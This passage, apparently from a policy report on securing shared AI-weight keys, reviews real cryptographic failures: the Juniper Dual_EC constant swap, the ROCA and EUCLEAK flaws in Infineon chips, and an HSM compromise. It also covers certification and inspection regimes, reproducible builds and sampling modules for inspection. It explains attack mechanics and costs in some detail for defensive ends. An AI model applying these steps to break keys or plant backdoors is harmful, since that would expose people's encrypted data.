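Someone with access to Juniper's source code then changed the x-coordinate of Q. Juniper shipped the new value to customers in versions released in August and September 2012. ScreenOS tested its generator by comparing a sample of output with a stored answer, and the intruder replaced the stored answer to match. By April 2013 someone had also added a fixed password that gave anyone who knew it full control of a device.

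Customers could not have detected the new Q by testing the output. They could have discovered that ScreenOS was using Dual_EC, because an unrelated programming error meant that the first and thirty-first bytes of its nonces were never zero. With sound random numbers, each of those bytes would be zero in one nonce in 256, on average, and the chance of seeing no zeros in either position in a thousand nonces is about 0.04%. But the error was present both before and after the intrusion, so it would not have revealed the change.

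In October 2013, Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS used self-generated points, apparently unaware that it had been shipping the intruder's Q for more than a year.

Juniper found the changes in a code review and announced them on 17 December 2015, without saying how they worked. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) reports that the next day the researcher Ralf-Philipp Weinmann pointed out an error message in the software, "EC PRNG KAT failure", from the self-test of an elliptic-curve generator. Researchers compared the altered software with Juniper's repaired version and found that the repair only put the old Q back, so anyone who knew d for that Q would regain access. In January 2016, after the press reported the researchers' findings, Juniper agreed to remove Dual_EC.

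### Decrypting a single VPN session

The researchers did not know the intruder's d, so they bought a Juniper SSG 550M, chose their own d and calculated a matching Q. They put this Q into a copy of the 2012 software and updated the self-test answer and a simple checksum to match. The device accepted the modified software because nobody had installed the certificate it needed to check Juniper's signature.

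They then set up three kinds of VPN on the device, connected to each from a computer and recorded the traffic. They recovered the state of Dual_EC from the nonce, then ran the generator forward, trying each result as the device's secret number until one produced the public value in the recording. That gave them the keys to a second exchange of messages, which gave them the keys to the traffic. They decrypted all three connections using only the packets recorded from each.

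One of the three used an older protocol that also mixes a password into the keys. The researchers had set that password themselves, but a real attacker would have had to guess it, and a strong password would have kept the connection secure. The newer protocol, IKEv2, does not mix the password into the keys, so it lacks this protection.

The experiment shows that replacing Q was enough to let an eavesdropper read VPN traffic. It is unknown whether the intruders read any because, according to Juniper, there was no way to detect use of the weakness.

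### Who asked for Dual_EC, and who changed it?

Juniper told congressional investigators that it added Dual_EC "at the request of a customer" but refused to name the customer, according to *Lynch joins letter questioning NSA response following supply chain hacks* (Office of Rep. Stephen Lynch). Reuters reported in October 2020 that Juniper had said much the same to security researcher Andy Isaacson in 2016. Isaacson and others believe the customer was an American government agency, because only the United States is known to have insisted on Dual_EC elsewhere.

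The most specific allegation comes from a 2021 Bloomberg investigation. According to PCrisk's *New Investigations Shed Light on the Juniper Attacks*, former insiders told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had made some future contracts conditional on Dual_EC, and that Juniper added it despite some engineers' concerns. The Defense Department declined to discuss this. The account is consistent with what Juniper told Congress, but even if true, it does not show that NSA knew d for Juniper's Q.

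Juniper Networks (2020) wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that it believed "a sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" had entered its network and altered the source code, but it did not name the state. Two people familiar with the case told Reuters that investigators had concluded it was China, but would not describe the evidence. The documents Bloomberg obtained reportedly attribute the intrusion to APT5, a Chinese state-backed group. China's foreign ministry replied that it was irresponsible to make such accusations without conclusive evidence, and pointed to the reports that NSA had created the back door. The American government had not publicly blamed anyone by January 2021, according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*.

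Congress learned little more. In January 2016, a House committee asked some two dozen agencies whether they used ScreenOS (Menn, 2016, *Congress to probe Juniper 'back door' exposure, possible U.S. involvement*). In June 2020, 16 members of Congress complained in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden that Juniper had still not revealed what its investigation found. According to Reuters, Juniper replied that it had never investigated why it installed Dual_EC. The NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report, but later said it could not find the report.

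### "Nobody but us"

The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that it can exploit and others cannot. Its Clipper chip of 1993 relied on this idea, encrypting each user's key with a second key known to the American government. Dual_EC looks like a better example, since its weakness is useless without the secret value d.

Whoever broke into Juniper's software chose a new d, worked out the matching Q and put that Q in the code. The intruder therefore did not need to steal or calculate the old d, and the change shut out anyone who knew it. Keeping d secret is not enough, because anyone who can alter the product can replace Q with one whose d they know. The intruder could have done the same even if Juniper had chosen its Q honestly and nobody had known its d.

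Juniper told Wyden that Dual_EC had "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins University cryptographer who took part in the analysis, told CyberScoop that this was technically true, because the hackers had not used Dual_EC to break in but had altered it once they had access. Juniper could also argue that anyone who can rewrite source code can plant any weakness. The fixed password supports that argument, since it also went unnoticed for more than two years.

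But an intruder had to log in to each device to use the password, while the new Q allowed silent decryption of recorded traffic. To get the same result from ScreenOS 6.1, the intruder would have had to replace the generator, disable X9.31 and lengthen the nonces, which would have given Juniper's engineers many more chances to notice. Green stressed on his blog, A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, that the attacker had changed only parameters because the hard work was already done.

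Three former intelligence officials told Reuters that NSA has since tightened its rules. Before seeking a back door, the agency must weigh the possible damage and arrange for some kind of warning if an adversary discovers and manipulates it. An agency that regularly used a back door would probably notice when its access stopped, but warning the victims might mean admitting how it knew.

Mathematical progress may also end a back door author's exclusive access. ScreenOS used the P-256 curve, on which calculating d from Q was thought to be impossible in practice. In December 2026 NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, after AI companies disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the algorithms NSA listed that 256-bit curves, including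 P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) also takes the advisory to mean that AI has weakened some curves. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that officials see no immediate threat. If Valsorda is right, outsiders with enough computing power may be able to calculate d for any of these Qs and decrypt VPN traffic they recorded years ago.

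### The risk to the state that plants the weakness

Suppose one of five states sharing a key to AI weights supplies all the hardware security modules and hides a weakness like Dual_EC in them. A foreign intelligence service breaks into the manufacturer and replaces the constant that the weakness depends on. The manufacturer signs the next firmware update without noticing the change, and all five states install it. The intelligence service may now be able to work out any new key the modules create and, if it has a copy of the encrypted weights, decrypt them. The state that planted the weakness has lost its secret access, and its most valuable technology is as exposed as its partners'.

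The United States may have been in a similar position. FCW's *Lawmakers press NSA for answers about Juniper hack from 2015* (2021) reports that, according to members of Congress, an adversary "likely controlled" the back door for about three years while many American agencies and businesses used the equipment. Manufacturers are still targets. In October 2025, F5, another American supplier of network equipment, disclosed that state-backed hackers had gained long-term access to its systems and stolen source code, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025).

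A firmware signature gives no protection if an intruder changes the code before the manufacturer signs it. The partners could compare each new version with the last and demand a reason for every changed constant, which might have exposed the new Q in 2012. They could also require the modules to hash every random number before sending it out, as Checkoway and his co-authors suggest, or to use separate generators for public values and secret keys. Hashing would have stopped both the intruder and anyone who knew the original d. The partners would still have to confirm that the hashing step runs, because the second generator that was supposed to protect Juniper's customers did not.

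## Infineon: serious flaws in certified security chips

Juniper's firewalls had a FIPS certificate that named X9.31 as their random number generator, although X9.31 never ran. Buyers who cannot take a device apart often rely on such certificates, which record a laboratory's finding that a product meets a written standard. Nobody can count the deliberate flaws that laboratories have missed, because the successful ones stay secret. But researchers have found serious accidental flaws in certified products, including chips from Infineon, a German company and one of the largest makers of security chips. How long those flaws lasted gives some idea of how well certification would work against sabotage.

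### What the laboratories examine

The United States and Canada run the programme that certifies products under FIPS 140. Under the current procedure, described in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), the maker chooses and hires an accredited laboratory. The laboratory reviews the module's documents and source code, compares the output of its algorithms with known answers, and checks it against the requirements for one of four security levels. If the module fails a requirement, the maker corrects the fault and resubmits the module. Government reviewers then read the laboratory's report and issue the certificate. A laboratory may not test a module that it helped to design or has a stake in, but it still depends on makers for its business.

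Infineon's chips are also certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme. The maker again normally commissions and pays for the evaluation. An accredited laboratory carries it out, and at the higher levels this includes trying to break the product. A public body in a participating country then certifies the result.

Most of the evidence stays confidential under both schemes. A buyer of a FIPS-certified module can read a public description of it, but not the source code or the full test report. An outsider who thinks a certified module breaks the rules can complain to the programme, which sends the complaint to the laboratory that tested the module. The laboratory may consult the maker before giving its opinion, and the government reviewers then decide. If export-control law prevents a report from leaving the United States, the American reviewers examine it alone and may then present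 the certificate to Canada for signature. A state sharing a key with the United States could similarly end up endorsing a module that it had not been allowed to examine.

Neither FIPS nor Common Criteria certification establishes that the manufacturer is honest. A FIPS laboratory checks the module against the standard, using documents and code that the manufacturer supplies. Common Criteria testers do attack the product, but they simulate an outsider who has obtained it rather than a manufacturer who built in a backdoor. The standard can also be the source of the problem, as it was when FIPS certification required products with Dual_EC to use the NSA's points.

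### ROCA: primes with a pattern

RSA is a common method of encryption and digital signature. The owner of an RSA key keeps two large primes, p and q, secret and publishes their product, N. Anyone who can split N back into p and q can decrypt the owner's messages and forge the owner's signatures. In 2017 nobody knew a practical way to do this for a properly made N of 2,048 bits.

A smart card can find a prime by picking random numbers and testing each one, but this is slow on a small chip. Infineon's software library took a shortcut. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out what it was without seeing any of the code, by studying a large number of keys that they had generated on the cards and exported. Every prime had the form

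p = kM + (65537<sup>a</sup> mod M)

Here M is the product of the first several primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. M is public and depends only on the key's length, so only k and a are secret. A number built this way is never divisible by any of the small primes in M, so the chip avoids testing many candidates that could not be prime.

The shortcut greatly reduced the primes' entropy. In a 512-bit RSA key, each prime is 256 bits long but has only 99 unpredictable bits, 37 from k and 62 from a.

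The pattern also appears in the public key, as a small example shows. With M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, primes larger than 7 can leave 48 different remainders when divided by M. The powers of 65537 leave only 12 of these: 1, 17, 47, 79, 83, 109, 121, 143, 151, 167, 169 and 173. The primes 227 (210 + 17) and 503 (2 × 210 + 83) both fit the pattern. Their product, 114,181, leaves a remainder of 151, which is also on the list because the product of two powers of 65537 is also a power of 65537. Anyone can therefore check N for the pattern without knowing p or q.

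In this example, one in four ordinary keys would pass the check by chance. With the M that Infineon used for 512-bit keys, the chance is one in 2<sup>154</sup>. The check takes microseconds on a laptop. It recognised all 3 million Infineon keys the researchers tried and gave no false alarms on a million keys from another library.

To find the primes, the researchers adapted a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996, which recovers a whole prime from half of its bits. An attacker who guesses the value of a correctly knows the remainder of p after division by M, which is as useful as knowing some of p's bits. The obstacle was the number of guesses, about 2<sup>62</sup> even for a 512-bit key. But M was 219 bits long and the method requires only 128, so the researchers could drop some of M's small primes. A smaller M leaves far fewer remainders to guess. In the example, dropping 7 makes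 M equal to 30 and reduces the 12 remainders to 4.

| Key length | Longest time on one processor core | Highest cost on rented Amazon computers, 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> years | $8 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 4,096 bits | 1.3 × 10<sup>9</sup> years | $4 × 10<sup>11</sup> |

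The average is half of each figure, and an attacker can divide the work among many machines. A thousand cores would break any 2,048-bit key in under two months. The figures for 2,048 bits and above are extrapolations, although the researchers broke 24 keys of 2,048 bits selected as unusually easy. A 4,096-bit key was easier to attack than a 3,072-bit one because of how Infineon chose M. It used the same M for all lengths from 1,984 to 3,936 bits, so a smaller part of each prime was predictable in a 3,072-bit key than in a 2,048-bit one. At 4,096 bits it switched to a larger M, which made the attack easier.

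### Five years on the market

The flawed code was in use by 2012, in products with FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates. The researchers told Infineon in February 2017 and the public that October. They estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. Many of these devices stored the code in permanent memory, so Infineon could not fix them with an update, and their owners had to replace them or load keys generated elsewhere.

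In 2017 Estonia's identity cards used RSA keys for tax forms, company business and voting. The researchers checked the keys of 130,152 randomly sampled citizens in the country's public directory and found that 55% of these citizens had vulnerable keys. All 4,414 people sampled from the e-residency scheme also had vulnerable keys. Breaking one card's key would have cost about $20,000 on average. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), the authorities blocked the affected cards on 3 November and issued new certificates, and officials reported no evidence of identity theft.

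The library in these chips lost entropy when it turned random numbers into primes. The random number generator was not at fault, so a laboratory could have taken a million samples from the physical source of randomness and found nothing wrong.

Partners in an AI project would probably not encrypt the weights themselves with RSA, which is too slow for large files. But their hardware security module might use RSA to protect its backups or the key shares it sends to each member. If it had a flaw like ROCA, anyone who obtained such a backup could decrypt it for about $40,000 at most, which an intelligence service could easily afford.

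The researchers criticise Common Criteria for giving products extra credit when their designs are hard for attackers to obtain. They think secrecy delayed the discovery of the flaw, which increased the number of vulnerable devices. They report that Infineon supplied the library only in compiled form, even for certification. Roche (2024) writes in *EUCLEAK* that Common Criteria laboratories do see source code. Practice may have varied, or the researchers may be describing what Infineon gave to companies building on its chips. If the evaluators did have the source code, their failure to find the flaw is more worrying.

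### EUCLEAK: fourteen years and about 80 evaluations

Thomas Roche works for NinjaLab, a small security company in Montpellier, and the flaw he found was in Infineon's code for ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. To sign a message, the chip picks a new secret number k and uses it with the private key d. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

s = k<sup>−1</sup>(h + rd)

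and h is a number computed from the message. The arithmetic again uses remainders. Everyone can see r, s and h, so anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve the equation for d and sign anything in the owner's name.

To compute k<sup>−1</sup>, Infineon's code used Euclid's algorithm, a series of divisions whose durations depend on the input. A probe held just above the chip picks up faint electromagnetic signals that reveal those durations. Infineon had anticipated this kind of attack, so its code first multiplied k by a random number to disguise it. But the random number had only 32 bits, so an attacker who worked out the disguised value from the timings could then try the roughly 4.3 billion possible multipliers.

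Roche estimates that the weakness had existed for more than 14 years. The chips and the vulnerable code had gone through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, all at the highest or second-highest level of resistance to attack.

The attacker must open the device's case and take measurements with the probe for a few minutes. Roche's basic equipment cost about €10,000. He used a better oscilloscope for some measurements, which added about €30,000, but he thinks the cheaper one would have been enough. Extracting the key from the measurements took about a day, and he expects better software could do it in less than an hour.

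He demonstrated the attack on the YubiKey 5, a popular login token. GCVE's *CVE-2024-45678* (2024), a public vulnerability record, also lists the YubiHSM 2, a small hardware security module from the same company, as affected. The attack requires physical access, which protects most users of a login token fairly well. A multinational key would be less well protected, because the state that hosts a module has as much time with it as its partners' guards and cameras allow. If members approve decryption by signing with smart cards, somebody who borrowed a card for an afternoon could copy its key and later forge that member's approval.

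Infineon had a working fix by July 2024, three months after Roche reported the flaw. It offered him a chip with the new code to test. He declined because he could not confirm the change without the source code, and he left that check to the certification laboratories.

### Ledger's attack on a hardware security module

In 2019 two researchers at Ledger, a French company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, took complete control of a major manufacturer's hardware security module. They did not name the maker or model, so its certification status is not public. According to the abstract of their talk, quoted in Schneier's *Hacking Hardware Security Modules*, major banks and large cloud companies use the manufacturer's products. Such customers commonly require a certificate.

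Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) reports 14 flaws in a hardware security module. An attacker who controlled the computer containing the module could extract every key without a password for the module. The researchers also altered its random number generator so that they could predict future keys, and bypassed the firmware signature check to install a back door that remained after a full update.

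The manufacturer cooperated and released new firmware that fixed the flaws. But an owner whose module already contained such a back door could have remained exposed after installing the update. Ledger adds that independent information about these modules is scarce, because they are expensive and sit in secure rooms where few researchers can examine them.

### Tamper labels and review queues, 2025–26

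Newer products have had problems too. In August 2025 the American company Entrust issued an advisory about its nShield modules, which consist of a security card inside a larger appliance, after outside testers found several ways to attack the appliance. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025) records that someone with physical access could get past the tamper label and open the case without leaving evidence. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59702*, an attacker with physical access and sufficient privileges could also falsify the record of tampering.

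Entrust replied in *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) that the testers had not reached the card or its keys, and that a software update prevented the attack they had demonstrated through a USB port. It pointed out that both certification schemes expect owners to keep the modules in physically secure places. That is a fair defence for a bank that guards its own module, but in a partnership, one member may be guarding a module against the others. Witnesses at a key ceremony would check the tamper label and the log for signs of interference.

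The American programme has also struggled to keep up with its work. Lawlor (2025), in slides from a testing laboratory, counted 236 modules in process in late September 2025 and only seven certificates issued in August and September. He estimated that the programme had about 15 people. The rules can be unclear even to applicants. Geomys, which maintains cryptography software for the Go programming language, reported that its laboratory had apparently not requested some entropy data that NIST might require. The relevant test procedures did not seem to be public, so Geomys had relied on the laboratory to know what was needed.

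### Could a saboteur have done the same?

No evidence suggests that Infineon weakened its chips deliberately. Nemec and colleagues describe ROCA as an unintended result of speeding up key generation. Infineon confirmed the flaw and notified the affected companies.

But if an intelligence service had ordered an engineer to write exactly the same code, the chips would have produced the same keys and passed the same certification tests. After the discovery, Infineon could have said that the shortcut saved time on a slow chip, which is the explanation the researchers consider most likely. It could even have cited a similar method for generating primes quickly on small devices, which two cryptographers published in 2006. The main difference is that their method picks a new random number where Infineon's library always used 65537, and their version does not have the weakness. A saboteur could have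 replaced the random number with a constant and called it a simplification. It would have been just as easy to say that the 32-bit multiplier behind EUCLEAK was meant to save time.

Examining the chip could not establish whether the flaw was deliberate. For Dual_EC, the best evidence of intent came from internal documents and press reports that emerged years after the standard appeared. Partners who found a flaw in a shared module might have no such records. They would have to decide whether to accuse an ally over what looked like an ordinary engineering mistake.

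A competent saboteur would probably have hidden ROCA better, because anyone can detect its pattern in a public key, including rival intelligence services that could exploit it. Hiding it would not have been hard. Nemec and his co-authors note that a small change, such as using numbers other than 65537 to generate p and q, would defeat their test but would not necessarily make the keys safe from similar attacks.

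Outsiders found all of these flaws, mostly without access to source code and on modest budgets, so a maker considering sabotage has to expect that somebody will eventually look. Exposure could ruin its business, which is a real deterrent, especially for a company that sells to many countries. But ROCA lasted at least five years and EUCLEAK about 14, and repairing a device doesn't recover AI weights that have already been copied. The known cases also leave out any flaws that nobody has found.

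The researchers had advantages that partners in an AI project might lack. Infineon's cards were cheap and easy to buy, and some let the owner export private keys, which revealed the pattern in the primes. Roche spent two years on his project, on and off, and worked out most of the attack on an inexpensive programmable card that let him load keys he had chosen. A module built specially for five governments might exist in only a few dozen copies, all locked away. To get similar scrutiny, the partners could insist on a module that uses widely sold chips, buy spare units for their own specialists to take apart, and require a test mode that exports keys.

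## Inspecting another state's equipment: Switzerland, the EU and Britain's Huawei centre

States that do not want to rely on a certificate can examine the equipment themselves. Switzerland did this with Crypto AG's machines, apparently with success. According to the GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that investigated the affair, all the checks showed that the company had never sold weak devices to the Swiss authorities. The delegation says this was because Swiss officials could examine the devices and sometimes influence their design. The officials also found weaknesses in several device types and fixed them without the company's help.

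### The Omnisec devices

Another Swiss company did sell weak devices to the federal government. The GPDel did not name it, but Swiss television identified it as Omnisec, a Crypto AG competitor founded in 1987. Swissinfo's *Second Swiss firm allegedly sold encrypted spying devices* reports that several federal agencies bought Omnisec's OC-500 series machines, as did UBS, the country's largest bank. The buyers included both of Switzerland's intelligence services, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG*. The authorities noticed the problem only in the mid-2000s. It is unclear whether they warned UBS, which said it had no indication that sensitive data had been exposed.

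Ueli Maurer, a Swiss cryptologist who advised Omnisec for years, told Swiss television that the NSA had contacted the company through him in 1989. His account does not show who weakened the OC-500 or how. Crypto Museum says the CIA owned Omnisec.

Omnisec developed its products in Switzerland, as Crypto AG did, so officials should have had the same chance to examine them. Crypto AG's Swiss customers may have fared better for two other reasons. The company's owners had agreed to sell secure machines to certain countries, including Switzerland, so there may have been nothing to find. Swiss intelligence also knew from 1993 that the company exported weak devices, and the GPDel says this inside information substantially helped the government check its own equipment. Omnisec may be the better test of what inspectors can do without such information, and they took years to notice the problem with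 its devices.

### Buying only from domestic makers

The GPDel concluded that the Swiss government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers, because it has almost no influence over how trustworthy they are. Suppliers should be demonstrably Swiss-owned and should develop and produce their devices in Switzerland. The army should also keep enough experts to assess what the government buys. The GPDel adds that these experts need practice in breaking ciphers, because finding a weakness takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it.

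Crypto AG and Omnisec would both have looked like domestic suppliers under this rule. Insisting on proof of Swiss ownership would have excluded Crypto AG, but the federal police had tried to find its owners and failed.

The government's reply to the GPDel accepted the recommendation only "as far as possible". In 2021 all the encryption it used for its two lower levels of classified information came from foreign suppliers, and it could not inspect Apple, which made its officials' phones. Only one Swiss-controlled company still offered encryption products. Buying everything from that company would give it a monopoly, and its expertise would disappear if it went bankrupt. A contract could not stop its owners from selling it to a foreign buyer. A Swiss company with a branch in the United States, France or China might also have to cooperate with the authorities there. The government thought buying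 Swiss products was mostly realistic for a few critical users, such as the intelligence service and the foreign ministry's embassy network. It also saw practically no advantage in a secret Swiss design over an open-source one, because somebody has to check the implementation either way.

The rule has a more basic problem with a shared key, because a hardware security module (HSM) made in one member state is foreign to all the others. No single device could satisfy five states that each bought only at home. Each state could hold its share in a domestic module, provided that all the modules followed the same public method for using the key jointly. This is attractive for states with a security industry. Most of the nine countries in Forethought's plan could probably build or commission a suitable module at considerable cost, but they would likely still depend on foreign chips and design software.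 States that bought a partner's module would need the right to inspect it.

### The EU's second evaluation

European Union members exchange classified information using one another's encryption products, so Council Decision 2013/488/EU requires a second evaluation of each product by a qualified authority from a member state that took no part in its design or manufacture. Only some members have such an authority, including Germany, France and the Netherlands.

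The Council of the European Union's *Information Assurance Security Policy on the Approval and Withdrawal process*, approved in April 2026, describes the approval procedure. The "producing member state" first evaluates the product and approves it for national use. A second state then evaluates it and sends a recommendation to the Council's secretariat. Two committees of national experts each have two weeks to object or ask for more time, and the Council gives final approval. The committees automatically receive only the letter of recommendation, and members have to ask for the evaluation report.

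The producing state has much more power once a product is in use. If someone discovers an urgent security problem, that state's authority is "the sole entity responsible for assessing the risk", although in exceptional cases the Council's security committee can recommend changing an approval after consulting that authority. The policy also appears to let the producing state add a new software version to an approved product by notifying the secretariat. Separate guidelines on second evaluations may limit this. If they do not, a state could submit sound firmware for evaluation and later release a weakened version. Partners sharing an AI key would do better to require a second evaluation of every update before any module accepts it.

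An EU institution or member state with an urgent operational need can ask for an interim approval, which can bypass the second evaluation. The applicant must state where the product was made, who generates its keys and how. The Council does not publish which products have interim approval.

A second evaluator can also have reasons to keep quiet about a weakness. Germany, France and the Netherlands belonged to Maximator, the alliance that exchanged the algorithms used in Crypto AG's weakened machines. If one of them had made such a machine and another had evaluated it, the evaluator might have preferred to exploit the weakness. The rule is stronger if the buyers choose the evaluator, or if several states evaluate the product and any one of them can block it.

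Membership can also change. The Council of the European Union's *List of Approved Cryptographic Products with completed Second-Party Evaluation* (2020) warned that some products would lose their approval at the end of the transition period after Britain's withdrawal, presumably because Britain had helped make or evaluate them. An AI partnership would need a similar rule for a departing member's devices.

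The EU is replacing the 2013 decision. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2025) records that the security committee endorsed a new text in November 2025, but the public version omits that text. A list of Council papers in the Austrian Parliament's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that preparations were still under way on 6 October 2026, when the Council circulated a draft statement for the minutes. The April policy keeps the second evaluation.

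### NATO's evaluator

NATO's Military Committee approves encryption products for information classified NATO SECRET and above after a central agency called SECAN, which the NSA runs, has evaluated them. National authorities can approve products for lower classification levels.

This gives the alliance access to some of the world's best codebreakers, who are more likely than most evaluators to find a subtle mistake. It also gives NSA detailed knowledge of its allies' strongest devices, and nobody outside the United States has an equivalent role checking American ones. NSA helped produce the breakable lookalike of a NATO cipher machine for Türkiye. If an AI partnership with an American-made HSM copied NATO's arrangement, the United States would evaluate its own device, which the EU's rule would forbid.

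### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain tried a more intensive form of inspection with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, whose products BT had chosen for its network in 2005. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its few dozen staff held high-level British security clearances. They could read the source code of products used in British networks, test the hardware and question Huawei's engineers. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, guided their work.

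In 2013 parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei's own employees were checking its equipment and recommended that GCHQ staff take over much of the work. After a review, the government kept the existing staff, partly because it feared that outsiders would not have the same access to Huawei's code and engineers. It gave GCHQ the lead in choosing the centre's senior managers. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior GCHQ official, with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported on the centre each year, and outside auditors checked the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

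| Oversight Board's report | Main conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| 2015 to 2017 | The centre worked independently, and Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks |
| 2018 | Only limited assurance, because of shortcomings in Huawei's engineering |
| 2019 | Further serious defects, and no material progress on those reported in 2018 |
| 2020 | Limited assurance again, after flaws that forced operators to take extraordinary measures |
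| 2021 | Still only limited assurance |

According to the 2019 report, for example, one version of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 full copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies. Some of the versions had publicly known flaws. To fix a newly reported flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have had to find and repair every affected copy. The same software made more than 600 calls to memory-copying functions that do not check whether the data will fit. Attackers commonly exploit such calls to gain control of a program.

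Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ responsible for defence, blamed these defects on poor engineering and did not believe that they came from Chinese state interference. But a deliberate flaw would have been hard to recognise among so many accidental ones, and an attacker could have used the accidental ones too.

The Huawei centre's findings did not decide what happened to the equipment. In January 2020 the government allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks, despite American pressure to exclude it. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk, because Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components. In July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei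 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Many Conservative members of parliament had wanted to exclude Huawei from the start, so the security case may not have been the only reason for the ban.

A decade of inspection produced a long list of flaws but no public finding of a Chinese back door. The lack of such a finding is weak evidence that none existed, because for much of the period the centre could not show that the code it read was the code in the networks. An HSM should be easier to inspect than a mobile network, since it does fewer things and needs much less software. The partners could also set conditions before buying it, whereas Britain already depended on Huawei when the centre opened.

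### Does the device run the code that inspectors read?

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into machine code, which the device runs. Inspectors who read the source code need to know that the machine code in the device came from it.

Inspectors can try to verify installed software by compiling the source code again and comparing the result with what is installed, but the two often differ even when everyone is honest. Build tools may insert the date and time or the name of the build folder, or include files in whatever order the computer happens to list them. Programs built from the same source on different days can therefore differ in thousands of places. An inspector would have to explain every difference, and a harmful one could be very small. The intruder who took over Juniper's back door needed to change only a 32-byte constant and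 the stored answer to a self-test.

Huawei's problem went beyond timestamps. According to the Oversight Board's 2019 report, the company lacked good control over which components went into each build, and it used outdated tools, some of which gave different results from the same input. The centre could check individual products with Huawei's help, but this was slow and had to be repeated as the software changed.

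A reproducible build prevents these differences. The developers set a fixed date for the tools to record, sort the files, and specify the exact version of every tool and component. Anyone who follows the instructions then gets a bit-for-bit identical program. The privacy-protecting Tor Browser and the Bitcoin software Bitcoin Core are built this way, and volunteers have made most of the thousands of packages in the Debian operating system reproducible.

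For a shared HSM, the check would work as follows:

1. The maker gives every member the source code and build instructions.
2. Each member reads the code and compiles it on its own computers.
3. The members compare short fingerprints (hashes) of the results, which match only if the programs are identical.
4. The maker signs the firmware, and the members confirm that removing the signature leaves the program they built.
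5. The module accepts the firmware only if enough members have signed it as well.

Without the last step, the maker could sign a different version and install it later. The members must also confirm what the module contains by reading its memory chips directly with their own equipment, because a rigged module can report the expected fingerprint. NSA's altered version of the Philips UA-8295, for example, gave the same checksum as the original. An HSM's tamper protection is designed to prevent this kind of reading, so in practice the members would probably have to do it on spare units.

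The compiler can also be rigged. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the American computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserted a back door whenever it compiled a system's login program. It also recognised its own source code and added the same behaviour to any new copy of itself, so the source code of both programs could be clean. If all members used this compiler, their fingerprints would match even though every copy contained the back door.

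The American researcher David A. Wheeler developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling. The members compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been rigged, the final program should be identical to the one its makers supplied, even though the members started with a different compiler. If it has been rigged, the two programs would differ, unless the unrelated compiler had been rigged in the same way.

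The members should also build from the source code they reviewed. In 2024 someone planted a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. A crucial piece of the back door was in the packaged release but not in the public development code, so anyone who rebuilt the tool from the package would have reproduced the back door exactly. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it because logging in to a test machine was taking about half a second longer than usual.

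### Choosing which devices to open

Nobody can make a bit-for-bit copy of a chip and compare it with the original. Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem in planning how to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads. Inspectors need an instrument that confirms that a sealed container holds a warhead, but the state that owns the warhead needs to be sure the instrument won't reveal the warhead's design. Each side has reason to distrust an instrument built by the other. Once the instrument has measured a real warhead, the owner will not let the inspectors take the instrument away, because it may have stored secret data.

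One solution is to build many supposedly identical instruments. The inspectors choose at random which one to use and take others home to dismantle. An HSM poses the same problem, because no member would let another open a module that had held the key. The partners could order 20 modules, choose some at random to open, and use one of the rest.

If k of N modules are rigged and the inspectors open m, the chance that they miss all the rigged ones is

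C(N − k, m) / C(N, m)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. With 20 modules, four of them rigged, there are 15,504 ways to choose five to open. In 4,368 of these all five are sound, so the inspectors miss the sabotage about 28% of the time.

| Rigged modules out of 20 | Chance of missing all when opening 5 | Opening 10 | Opening 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
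| 4 | 28% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.0005% | 0 |

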